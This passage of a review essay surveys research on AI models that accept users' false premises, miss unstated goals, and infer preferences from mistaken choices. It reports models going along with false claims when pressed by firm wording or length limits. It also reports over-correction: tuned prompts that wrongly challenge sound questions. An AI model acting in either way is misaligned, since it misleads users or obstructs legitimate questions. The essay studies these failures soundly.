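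Adding background about the user raised the share of accepted claims by only 0.4 percentage points on average. A length limit alone raised it by 8.9 points, a mild scope instruction by 10.1, and all the additions together by 32.6. Stronger discouragement had a larger effect. With a 50-word limit and no scope instruction, GPT-5.1 accepted 10 per cent of the claims. With wording such as "no need to verify the basics" it accepted 61 per cent, and when the user wanted text to paste straight into a paper, 87 per cent. Telling it to ignore safety guidelines and not question the premise lowered the figure to 38 per cent, perhaps because such orders trigger refusals.

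Chen and colleagues counted silent corrections as corrections, so the users' request for no comments does not excuse the models. A model could have passed by writing about the 2012 launch without explanation. This would not work for an invented event, such as the merger of OpenAI and Anthropic that another instruction takes for granted. Users who ask for no disclaimers also believe that their facts are right, so the woman's wish for a short answer does not mean she would want a false belief about her wall left uncorrected.

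### Does the model register the error?

Chen and colleagues argue that the models detect the mistake but fail to act on it. To test this, they examined 134 claims that a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted when they were part of a task. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers, for every word or piece of a word. *Attention* determines how much each earlier word contributes to that computation.

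The hidden states for the false claim were almost identical whether it appeared alone or as part of a task, with a similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The model also predicted the false words about equally well in both settings. But in the early layers, it gave the claim about 0.6 times as much attention in a task as it did when the claim appeared alone. The states leading to a correction and those leading to compliance differed most in the middle layers. In later layers, attention to the claim in a task rose to more than twice the level for the claim alone, apparently too late to change the answer.

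This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model noticed the claims were false. The researchers compared the same false claims in two settings but didn't include true claims as a control. True claims would probably also produce similar hidden states in both settings, and an unusual name would be surprising in both. The comparison shows that the task left the model's representation of the claim largely unchanged, but not that the model represented the claim as false.

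Their attempt to restore the corrections is more convincing. Using 30 separate pairs of requests, they calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states when it corrected a claim and when it complied. When they added this difference to a middle layer while the model answered the 134 requests, it at least questioned the false claim in 58 per cent of them, up from none. In a small test, adding random numbers of the same size had this effect in only 10 per cent. The model therefore had what it needed to object in many of these cases. The method is not yet a practical remedy, because the model's accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning exam fell from 78 to 61 per cent. Instructing the model to check the user's facts did not lower its exam score, but restored only about 20 per cent of the corrections.

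Guo and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and correction in 15 older models. All did worse when a user took a false claim for granted than when a user asked whether it was true. More knowledge about a claim did not necessarily make a model better at countering it.

*Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) offers an account of why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs, drawing on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. In linguistics, *accommodation* means quietly accepting something a speaker has taken for granted so that the conversation can go on. For example, when a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister", listeners usually accept that she has a sister without asking. *Epistemic vigilance* is the checking that protects listeners from believing everything they hear.

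Such an explanation fits the effect of firm wording, because a listener has to be ruder to challenge a claim that the speaker treats as settled. It would also fit the finding in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) that how well a model recognises a false political presupposition depends partly on the grammatical construction that introduces it. Training on people's ratings, which can reward agreement, may strengthen the tendency to leave false claims unchallenged.

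Accommodation and diverted attention are compatible, since diverted attention could be how accommodation happens inside a network. But accommodation alone does not obviously explain why a word limit matters so much and the user's claim to expertise so little. People tend to defer to experts, and the background that Chen and colleagues added often presented the user as one. The word limit may also matter simply because a correction takes up words and the model has been told to use few.

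### The cost of correcting too much

Zhu and colleagues tried to get a model to point out more mistakes by having a program search for the best instructions telling it to watch for them. The instructions raised the correction rate on the cancer questions to 80 per cent, but the model also found fault with 41 per cent of 150 questions that doctors had confirmed were sound.

Suppose the same rates held for 1,000 ordinary questions, 130 of which contained a false presupposition. The assistant would correct 104 of those 130 and wrongly challenge 357 of the other 870. More than three-quarters of its challenges would be mistaken, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

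Wang and colleagues found this trade-off across four sets of questions and several families of models. Almost every method that caught more false presuppositions also rejected more true ones. They scored answers from 1 to 5. For a question with a false presupposition, 5 meant a clear and complete correction. For a sound question, it meant a direct answer without needless doubt. If *g* is the average gain in score on the first kind of question and *l* the average loss on the second, then at a base rate of 13 per cent a method improves the overall score only if

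0.13*g* > 0.87*l*, or *g* > 6.7*l*

The gain has to be at least 6.7 times the loss. Gemini 3 Flash's results on the cancer questions show how demanding this is. These are averages over four settings, which differed in the documents or web search available to the model:

| Method | False presupposition | Sound question | Overall at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 2.39 | 4.99 | 4.65 |
| Instructions tuned on both kinds of question | 3.12 | 4.88 | 4.65 |
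| Instructions tuned only on false presuppositions | 4.81 | 2.88 | 3.13 |

The instructions tuned only on false presuppositions nearly solve the original problem but make answers to sound questions much worse. Those tuned on both gain 0.73 on false presuppositions and lose 0.11 on sound questions, a ratio close to 6.7, so they do about as well overall as answering normally.

That tie depends on a base rate measured on 100 questions. At a base rate of 6 per cent, the gain would have to be nearly 16 times the loss to break even, and at 20 per cent only four times. Cancer patients may well be wrong more often than the average ChatGPT user, in which case the balanced instructions would do better overall.

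The calculation also gives equal weight to a point lost on one question and a point gained on another. For the family of the woman with lymphoma, a missed correction could mean forgoing treatment, while an unnecessary one would take them a minute to read. If a missed point on a false-presupposition question is seven times as bad as a lost point on a sound one, the required ratio drops to about one. For a wrong launch date in a school essay, the ratio of 6.7 may be about right. An assistant should be more willing to raise a doubt when the mistake would be serious and the doubt can be stated briefly. One line about leaks below a list of dehumidifiers would meet both conditions.

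Better fact-checking would ease the trade-off. Wang and colleagues asked models to judge individual presuppositions as true or false, and found that the models tended to reject any they could not confirm. Without documents, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 per cent of the false presuppositions in the cancer questions but accepted only 33 per cent of the true ones. When it reasoned first, it rejected 98 per cent of the false ones and accepted 22 per cent of the true ones.

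The cancer figures may understate how well the models do. In one of the sound questions, an oncologist has advised a pregnant patient to end her pregnancy. The researchers recorded the presupposition as "terminating the pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment". A checker could reasonably reject that as a general statement, even though the patient's question is sound. On questions built from a database of simple facts, where this problem should be smaller, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 92 per cent of the false presuppositions and accepted 74 per cent of the true ones. Web search raised these figures only to 94 and 76 per cent.

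None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, and the models they did test differed widely. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4 per cent of false claims, while other models of the time accepted 30 to 60 per cent. Low acceptance rates were therefore possible by early 2026, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the same model also challenges true claims.

### Telling a belief from a fact

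To help the woman, an assistant has to keep track of both the fact that the damp may come from a leak and the fact that she thinks it is condensation. If it loses track of her belief, it cannot understand why she wants a dehumidifier.

Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can distinguish what a user believes from what is true, using a set of 13,000 questions called KaBLE. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify ...* summarises the results for 24 models. The most recent were more than 90 per cent reliable at telling true statements from false ones, yet all 24 had trouble recognising that a user held a false belief when the user stated it in the first person. In this task, the user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is "yes" whether or not X is true, but models answered "no"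 more often when X was false.

The models may have been answering the wrong question, rather than being unable to represent a belief they know to be false. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) found evidence for this explanation by putting 1,000 of the statements, half of them false, to ten open-weight models and varying the verb in 18 ways. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the statement was true than when it was false. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate when the statement was false.

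One would expect the reversal if a model checks whether the statement is true instead of reading what the user said about it. Suppose a user writes that she seriously doubts a true statement and then asks whether she doubts it. A model that checks the statement finds that it is true and wrongly answers no. If the statement is false, the same method leads the model to answer yes, which is correct.

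The models' written reasoning supports this. In a sample of it, they checked the facts in 43 per cent of cases. When the statement was false, they answered correctly 25 per cent of the time if they had checked the facts and 76 per cent of the time if they had not. Nguyen and Salim then changed the instructions to see whether fact-checking was causing the errors. Averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false statements was 48 per cent with the original instructions, 81 per cent with instructions that forbade fact-checking and 37 per cent with instructions that required it. So the models could represent a false belief much more often than their first answers suggested. Even with fact-checking forbidden, they got about a fifth of these very simple questions wrong, and Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models.

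Confidence made the problem worse here too. Among the five largest models, accuracy on false statements stayed at 73 per cent or higher when users said they were up to 80 per cent confident, but fell by 18 to 48 points at 100 per cent confidence. If the woman says she is certain that it is condensation, such a model is more likely to get her belief wrong. In the experiments by Sathyanathan and colleagues, firmer wording also made models less likely to correct a false claim, so an assistant may both misjudge what a confident user believes and fail to challenge it.

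Forbidding fact-checks would be a poor remedy outside the laboratory because, as Nguyen and Salim warn, the same instruction could suppress corrections that users need. In comments to Science Media Centre Spain, the management scholar Carlos Carrasco-Farré instead proposes that the assistant first register what the user believes and then, if appropriate, check it. In the woman's case, it would note that she is buying a dehumidifier because she thinks the damp is condensation, and then tell her that a leaking pipe can leave the same patch on a wall.

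## What happens to the goals a user leaves unsaid?

Users can also hold false beliefs about the assistant. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) shows how a machine can carry out a request and still fail the person who made it, using the example of a customer who asks her bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month and charge it to her credit card. Instead, the chatbot takes the quickest route and pays at once, using all the money in her current account. She now owes overdraft fees and has nothing to pay them with.

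The card and the date were tacit goals, and she may have left them out because she assumed the chatbot knew about them. People do this constantly, usually without trouble. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) point out in *Goal Alignment* that nobody who asks a household robot for tea would tell it to use water, because they couldn't imagine making tea any other way. Leaving a goal out does no harm as long as the assistant behaves as the user expects. Otherwise, it can fulfil the request without achieving the goal.

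### When is a request misaligned?

Mechergui and Sreedharan turn this idea into a definition. They describe a situation by the set of facts that are true in it. An action can start only if certain facts hold, and it then adds some facts and removes others. A plan is a sequence of actions. The machine's model of the task consists of a starting situation Iᴿ and a description Dᴿ of what its actions do. The human's model of the machine consists of Iᴴ and Dᴴ instead, and it may be wrong. She states a goal Gᴴ, which may be only part of her true goal G*.

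Let T(π, I, D) be the situation that plan π leads to from I if actions work as D describes. The stated goal is *misaligned* if there is at least one plan π for which

T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊇ Gᴴ but T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊉ G*

In words, some plan achieves the stated goal in the machine's world without achieving the true one. For the bank customer,

Gᴴ = {rent paid}

G* = {rent paid, charged to the credit card, scheduled for the end of the month}

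The chatbot's plan pays the rent but leaves the current account empty. This outcome includes the one fact in Gᴴ but only one of the three in G*. If the user believes that the chatbot always pays by card at the end of the month, every plan she can imagine achieves all three, so "pay my rent" seems complete to her.

Whether a request is misaligned therefore depends on the assistant as well as the wording. The same request would be adequate for a chatbot that could only pay by card at the end of the month. Giving an assistant new abilities can make an old request misaligned, because it adds plans that the user never considered. The definition is also very broad, because a single bad plan makes a request misaligned even if the assistant would never choose it. Almost any short request to a capable assistant meets that definition. The practical concern is whether the assistant picks one of the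 bad plans.

### Working back from the user's plan

Asking the customer whether she wants anything else would not help much, since she thinks her request is complete. Mechergui and Sreedharan's method asks about particular facts, such as whether she would mind if the money came from her current account. To find the right facts, the machine uses a plan that she has supplied, showing how she expects it to do the task:

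1. It works through her plan using her model, and lists the facts she expects to be true at the end. The method assumes that her true goal is somewhere in this list.
2. If it can make the whole list true in its own world, it does so and asks nothing.
3. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time, starting with those whose answers it expects to be most useful.
4. It stops when it has a plan that achieves everything she has confirmed and everything it has not yet asked about, or when she confirms something it cannot achieve.

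The customer's plan might be to select the credit card and schedule the payment for the 30th. If the chatbot can do both, it does so without asking. If it has access only to her current account, it asks whether the payment has to go on the card. If she says yes, it reports that it has no acceptable plan and makes no payment.

To estimate which facts are goals, the machine looks for detours. If her plan is longer than the stated goal requires, she probably wants something that explains the extra steps. The probability that a fact *f* belongs to her goal is

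p(f ∈ G*) ∝ e^(−β|C(πᴴ) − C(π_f)|)

Here C counts the steps in a plan, πᴴ is her plan, and π_f is the shortest plan in her model that achieves both the stated goal and *f*. The number β represents how reliably people choose efficient plans.

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, a user tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb up to the good tea leaves and make tea, although there are poor leaves within easy reach. Suppose her plan takes six steps and making tea from the poor leaves takes two. If using the good leaves requires all six steps, it gets a weight of e⁰ = 1 when β is 1. A hot kettle, which the two-step plan would also provide, gets e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. But using the ladder explains the longer plan equally well. This robot can't climb ladders, so it has to ask whether the ladder matters. Once she says no, it can get the good leaves some other way. Over ten runs, the robot asked an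 average of 4.2 questions.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried the method on 25 standard planning problems, removing one fact from the goal of each. In 13 of them, the machine could deliver everything the user expected without asking any questions. In the others it sometimes asked many, averaging 29 on one problem with 55 candidate facts. They also assume that the machine has a correct model of the user's beliefs, which is often the hardest thing to obtain.

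Another assumption is that whatever the user asks for is part of her true goal. The woman with the damp wall expects to end up with a dry wall, so a machine using this method could ask whether that matters to her and send for a plumber. It would also buy the dehumidifier, because she asked for one. It would learn about the sale only if her stated plan included selling the flat.

### Goals that seem unavoidable

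*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know exactly what the user believes. In its example, a tourist asks how to get to an art museum. She doesn't know the city has a metro, so she expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, which she wants to see. She doesn't mention the centre because she thinks every route goes through it. The assistant knows about the metro and about roadworks on the streets above, so it sends her by metro and she doesn't see the centre.

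Tulli and colleagues call a state a *bottleneck* if every path from the start to the goal passes through it. An *implicit subgoal* is a bottleneck in the user's model that she also wants to visit. The city centre is a bottleneck on the tourist's mental map but not on the real map.

The assistant starts with a set of possible user models, such as one where the tourist knows about the metro and one where she doesn't, and looks for bottlenecks in each. To test whether the city centre is a bottleneck, it assigns a hypothetical penalty for going there that is larger than the reward for reaching the museum. If some route still has a positive total, the centre is avoidable in that model. The set of models can be infinite. Bottlenecks depend only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are to succeed, so a finite number of places and actions leaves a finite number of cases to check.

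The assistant treats every bottleneck it finds as a candidate subgoal. If one route passes through all of them, it takes that route without asking the user anything. Otherwise, it first asks about the candidates it can't reach at all, because it would eventually have to settle those.

In simulated mazes with 64 squares, the method took 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 when the assistant asked about every bottleneck. In a layout of four connected rooms, it saved no questions. Finding which combinations of subgoals the assistant could achieve took about five minutes even at this size, so the method is far from usable in a real city.

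Tulli and colleagues then showed 54 people two robots doing the same task. One asked a single targeted question and the other asked every possible question (22 for a tour guide, five for an office assistant). Thirty-seven participants said they would rather buy the first robot. The study also casts doubt on the method's assumption that users answer correctly. Participants chose the response that matched the best way of doing the task only 68 per cent of the time, and nearly all of them gave the wrong answer to a question about loading coffee beans.

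### Can language models recover hidden goals?

These methods need a formal description of the task and an exact planning program. Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models could recover the missing goals by reasoning. They created 500 problems in five standard planning domains: stacking blocks, making snacks for children, delivering packages, exploring with planetary rovers and pointing satellites. Each goal consisted of two to six facts, such as block 5 being on block 1. They removed some of these facts from the machine's copy of the goal, typically leaving about half. They also added two to four false facts to the human's model of the starting situation, so that the human would propose a plan that worked only in that model.

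Each language model received the human's and the machine's starting situations, the machine's incomplete goal and the human's plan, and had to name the human's complete goal. In the first experiment, the models answered straight away without asking any questions. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model, found 44 to 75 per cent of the hidden facts, depending on the domain, and Gemma-4-26B found 30 to 49 per cent.

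In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered as a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user with goals set by the researchers. The models then read its answers and tried to name the goal. This table gives the percentage of problems in which a model named every fact in the goal and added none:

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
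|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Snacks | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Packages | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Satellites | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Averaged over the five domains, Gemma improved from 18 to 24 per cent and Qwen fell from 29 to 24. With a second wording of the instructions, Gemma improved from 12 to 27 per cent and Qwen barely changed, from 23 to 24. The simulated user's replies led Qwen to add goals that the human did not have. With the first wording, Qwen did this in 11 per cent of its answers without questions, and in more than a third after reading the replies.

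The results reflect the quality of the simulated user's answers, and how well the models interpreted them, as much as the value of asking, so they don't show that questions don't help. The simulated user often listed the whole goal, which should have made the task easy. At other times it made false statements or said there were no goals beyond those already listed.

The finding that no model asked anything unprompted is also weaker than it sounds. The first experiment's instructions required a final answer in a set format, and nobody was there to reply to a question, so the models had less reason to ask than a chatbot talking to a customer would.

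The models were mid-sized open ones with 24 to 70 billion parameters, and so many Llama and Mistral runs failed to finish that most of the usable results come from Gemma and Qwen. The models also saw the user's plan and an exact statement of her beliefs about the starting situation, which an ordinary assistant doesn't have. But the goals were arbitrary, which made them harder to guess. Nothing about block 3 suggests that somebody wants it on block 4, whereas any assistant could guess that people dislike overdraft fees. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a leading assistant would pay the rent correctly.

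### What ordinary prompts leave out

Language models can fill many gaps from general knowledge. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured this for the standing instructions developers write when building a product on a language model. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), left half of them out of each prompt, and checked whether the models still met the omitted ones.

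In 41 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement reliably, meaning at least 98 per cent of the time. The figure was 71 per cent for formatting requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 23 per cent for requirements that apply in special circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. People are probably also most likely to forget requirements of this second kind.

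Developers did not seem to know which requirements they needed to state, since the models would have met 65 per cent of the requirements in existing prompts without any instruction. The models also followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew, with accuracy falling by up to 19 per cent, so stating every requirement was not a solution. This may be less of a problem for current models, since Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025.

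A developer who has learned what a prompt can safely leave out may have to learn it again when the model is updated, because the same prompt may no longer produce what the developer wants. When a new version of a model replaced an old one, performance was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20 per cent on unstated requirements as on stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to write text that readers could skim.

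An assistant that can use a phone or computer can also look for clues to tacit goals. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) contains 205 scenarios, based on actions available on an iPhone, in which the assistant could discover what the user had left out. Someone who turns on Do Not Disturb for a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts. Someone who asks the assistant to delete old documents doesn't want to lose files that have no backup, and the assistant can check for backups first.

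GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every requirement in 48 per cent of the scenarios. The generating program made scenarios harder until a leading model failed, and the researchers discarded any that all their screening models passed, so we can't infer that GPT-5.2-pro would mishandle half of all everyday requests.

### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Programmers' requests to coding agents give a better picture of what people leave out when researchers haven't arranged the omissions. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined the opening requests from 718 real sessions. In 88 per cent, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with a minor extra such as a link. About 5 per cent said what the program should do instead or why the user wanted a new feature. Kim and colleagues suggest that users may not realise this information is useful, or may not be clear about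 it themselves.

They then cut 381 standard test tasks down to match these requests. Seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer tasks on average. A closer analysis of four of the models found that leaving out the desired behaviour reduced success at fixing bugs by 8 points. Leaving out the steps for reproducing the bug, or details of the user's system, made no consistent difference. For new features, leaving out the motivation reduced success by 3.4 points on average, though the effect was statistically clear in only one model. This modestly supports Taylor's view that the inquirer's motivation is the most useful thing to establish. The test did not include the strongest models of the time.

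*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents respond to such gaps. Experienced programmers read 100 longer sessions from the same collection and judged that 47 began with instructions that were incomplete, incorrect or both. Following the instructions literally would not have been enough in any of the 47, but the agents did so in 22. In 16 they asked for clarification but accepted the user's mistaken view of the problem, and in nine they recognised the gap and acted on it.

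One of Ruan and colleagues' examples closely resembles the dehumidifier case. A user gets an error message because the computer can't find a package, so he asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. Asking him which version he wants wouldn't correct his belief that the package is missing.

The 47 per cent is probably too high for coding requests in general, because Ruan and colleagues included only sessions with more than eight turns, and sessions where the first attempt works often end sooner. The 19 per cent success rate is based on only 47 cases, so it is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

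In a separate test with 390 invented cases, Ruan and colleagues told models to work out the user's beliefs and background and use them when proposing a solution. Scores rose by 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 for Qwen3.8-27B, so both models could give better solutions than they did by default. But every case contained a mistaken belief, so the test can't measure how often the same instruction would lead a model to find a mistake where there wasn't one.

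*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured effect of missing requirements. Its 100 tasks are based on software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent could question a simulated client before it started work, but not afterwards. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, passing every acceptance test on 67 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, succeeded on 6 per cent of the same tasks with no client contact, 49 per cent after asking questions and 75 per cent with the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash, also weaker than Astra, succeeded on 5, 39 and 71 per cent in the same three conditions.

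Some of this gap arises because the tests work only if the program starts in a specific way and its output takes a specific form, so an agent could fail over a detail that a real client would accept. The simulated client was unusually helpful. It had the complete requirements, and a second model checked its replies. Real clients had revealed their requirements more gradually. On average, about 31 per cent of the requirements missing from the initial request came up only after the first quarter of the conversation.

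When an assistant misses a tacit goal, the user may not complain. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had language models assess 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models classed 63 per cent as failures, and in 79 per cent of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. A very common type was the *silent mismatch*, in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's but its answer is plausible enough that neither remarks on it.

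The figure of 79 per cent is high partly because in most of the conversations the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object. Among longer conversations, 50 per cent of failures drew no visible complaint. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single messages. These models failed much less often. Most of their failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers. Even a user who says thank you, as the tourist may well do on coming out of the metro at the museum, may not have got everything she wanted.

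## Can preferences be read from the choices of someone who is mistaken?

When users neither say what they want nor complain when they don't get it, an assistant can still observe their choices. But a choice depends on what a person believes as well as what she wants, so someone who is mistaken can make the same choice as someone who wants something different.

Suppose two people each have a damp wall, and a dry wall is worth 10 to both of them. A dehumidifier costs 1 and works only against condensation. A plumber costs 2 and works only against a leak. Doing nothing scores 0. Person A thinks the damp is 80 per cent likely to be condensation, and otherwise a leak. Person B puts condensation at only 20 per cent, but calling a plumber would involve her neighbour, and the unpleasantness would cost her 12. Each option scores 10 times the chance that it works, minus its costs:

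| | Dehumidifier | Plumber | Nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at first | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 | 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 | 0 | Dehumidifier |
| B at first | 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 | 0.8 × 10 − 2 − 12 = −6 | 0 | Dehumidifier |
| A, certain it is a leak | −1 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 | Plumber |
| B, certain it is a leak | −1 | 10 − 2 − 12 = −4 | 0 | Nothing |

Both buy the dehumidifier, A because of what she believes and B because of what she wants to avoid. Nobody could tell them apart from the purchase alone. Once they learn for certain that it is a leak, A calls the plumber and B does nothing.

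The purchase does rule out some combinations of belief and desire. Let *p* be the probability a buyer gives to condensation and *n* the cost to her of involving the neighbour. She buys the dehumidifier if it beats both doing nothing and calling the plumber, which works out as

p > 0.1 and p > (9 − n)/20

Someone who buys the dehumidifier and doesn't mind involving the neighbour at all must think condensation is at least 45 per cent likely. If her reluctance to involve him is 7 or more, she buys it at any probability of condensation above 10 per cent. The woman who is selling her flat has A's belief and B's reluctance. She also buys the dehumidifier, but if she learned of the leak, she would do nothing, like B.

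An observer who assumed that people know the facts would avoid the difficulty but badly misread A's purchase. Economists often make this assumption under the name of *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a strong assumption. If A had known about the leak, she would have scored the dehumidifier at −1 and the plumber at 8. The observer could therefore explain her purchase only by supposing that she values owning a dehumidifier, for its own sake, at more than 9. An assistant that drew this conclusion would keep offering her dehumidifiers after the pipe was fixed.

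### Working back from behaviour to reward

A *reward function* scores outcomes numerically to represent what a person wants, and a system can maximise that score. Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores highly on a given reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* finds a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A typical method guesses a reward function, predicts how someone with that reward function would behave, compares the prediction with what the person did, and adjusts the guess. Because people are not perfectly consistent, many methods assume that they choose better options more often, but not always. This assumption, called *Boltzmann rationality*, uses the same kind of formula that Morris and colleagues fitted to choices between homes.

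Inferring preferences from choices can work very well. Rawat and Rust describe how Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips on Google Maps to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers have a fair idea of what their choices will lead to, so those choices are probably good evidence of what they want. Someone with a damp wall may never have had one before, so their choices may be weaker evidence.

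A reward function is *identifiable* if enough of the available kind of data would determine it. In general, rewards are not identifiable from behaviour. In a problem with ten situations and three possible actions in each, knowing exactly how often a person takes each action gives 20 independent numbers. Rawat and Rust count about 300 unknowns, which cover her rewards, her beliefs about what each action leads to and the rate at which she discounts the future. They also note that scoring each action by the logarithm of how often she takes it gives a reward function that always fits her behaviour perfectly, though it only restates what she does as what she wants.

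Two reward functions can fit past behaviour equally well and still predict different behaviour when the world changes. This is the serious part of the problem for an assistant, which can predict that the woman will buy another dehumidifier without a theory of her desires, but needs one to know what she would want done about a leak.

### Inferring the mistake along with the preference

If beliefs and desires produce choices together, an observer can try to infer both at once. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that does this. It describes a person by five things: her beliefs, how much she values each outcome, whether and how she gives in to temptation, how steeply she discounts the future, and how erratically she chooses. Calling the whole description θ, the model applies Bayes' rule:

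P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

A description gains probability if it was plausible to begin with and makes the observed actions likely.

In the damp wall example, almost all the evidence about the buyer's preferences comes from what she does after her beliefs change. If the observer thinks she is equally likely to be A or B, and people choose an option with probability proportional to e raised to its score, then A buys the dehumidifier 99.8 per cent of the time. B buys it 73 per cent of the time, because doing nothing is nearly as good for B. One purchase therefore raises the probability that the buyer is A from 50 to 58 per cent. If she then learns of the leak and calls a plumber, the probability rises to about 99 per cent.

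Evans and colleagues were particularly interested in how false beliefs interact with temptation. Their model allows *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where *k* measures the person's impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet take the $100 on day 30. A *naive* person doesn't foresee this switch, while a *sophisticated* person foresees it and plans around it.

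In their examples, a man walks through a small grid of streets looking for lunch. In one, he takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop just before he gets there. If he had wanted doughnuts all along, he could have gone to a nearer branch. The model infers that he is either very erratic or naive about temptation, and that if he is naive, he values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to walk past them. In another, he reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. He may be a sophisticated person avoiding temptation. But if the observer learns that a noodle shop on the longer route was closed, another explanation is that the man wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The same walk can show a preference for vegetarian food or for noodles, depending on what he believed.

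Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area, showed them earlier trips on which he chose the café, and then showed them the two walks. People rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people, who weren't told what he liked or knew, wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned false beliefs ("He did not know there was a closer location") or a simple preference. The model and people gave their highest scores to the same three explanations.

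In the last test, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that he preferred the café, whereas a version without temptation implied that he preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people, 54 per cent said he preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, but that is one standard error (√(0.54 × 0.46/50) ≈ 0.07). The 95 per cent margin is about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still shows that many people reject the rule that a person likes best whatever he chooses most often.

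Because the walker was invented, nobody could check whether he preferred the café. Agreement shows that the model reasons somewhat like people, but people may share its errors, and Evans and colleagues name a better standard of comparison as a priority for further work. Their model also treats beliefs and desires as independent before taking any behaviour into account. But the woman with the damp wall wants to avoid the neighbour, and this wish helps sustain her belief in condensation. An observer who ignored this link would think it a coincidence that she had both, and so would underestimate the probability of the true explanation.

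Newer work takes the same approach. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a language model's preferences in repeated games together with the ways its choices fail to satisfy them. If several explanations of its mistakes are plausible, the estimate of its preferences stays correspondingly uncertain. An assistant would do well to be similarly cautious. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers the cognitive limits of simulated agents from their actions, and its average error fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps. However, it had trouble distinguishing some agents because different limits can lead to similar actions. The true limit was also always among the values the method considered, which nobody can guarantee for a person.

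### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which mistakes people could make. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that we can't avoid this by inferring a person's mistakes from the simplest account of her that fits everything she does.

They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her reasoning, false beliefs and biases. Together these produce her *policy* π, which specifies what she does in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) = π. To give the observer the best possible chance, they assume it already knows π perfectly.

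1. **Every reward function fits.** For any R at all, there is a planner that ignores the reward it receives and always outputs π. Without some restriction on planners, behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

2. **Some of the pairs that fit are absurd.** Armstrong and Mindermann single out three, shown here as accounts of person B:

| Planner and reward | What it means | Person B |
|---|---|---|
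| Always outputs π; reward is 0 everywhere | She wants nothing and acts by rote | Doesn't care about the wall, money or the neighbour |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward; reward is 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly | Loves buying dehumidifiers until she hears of a leak, then loves doing nothing |
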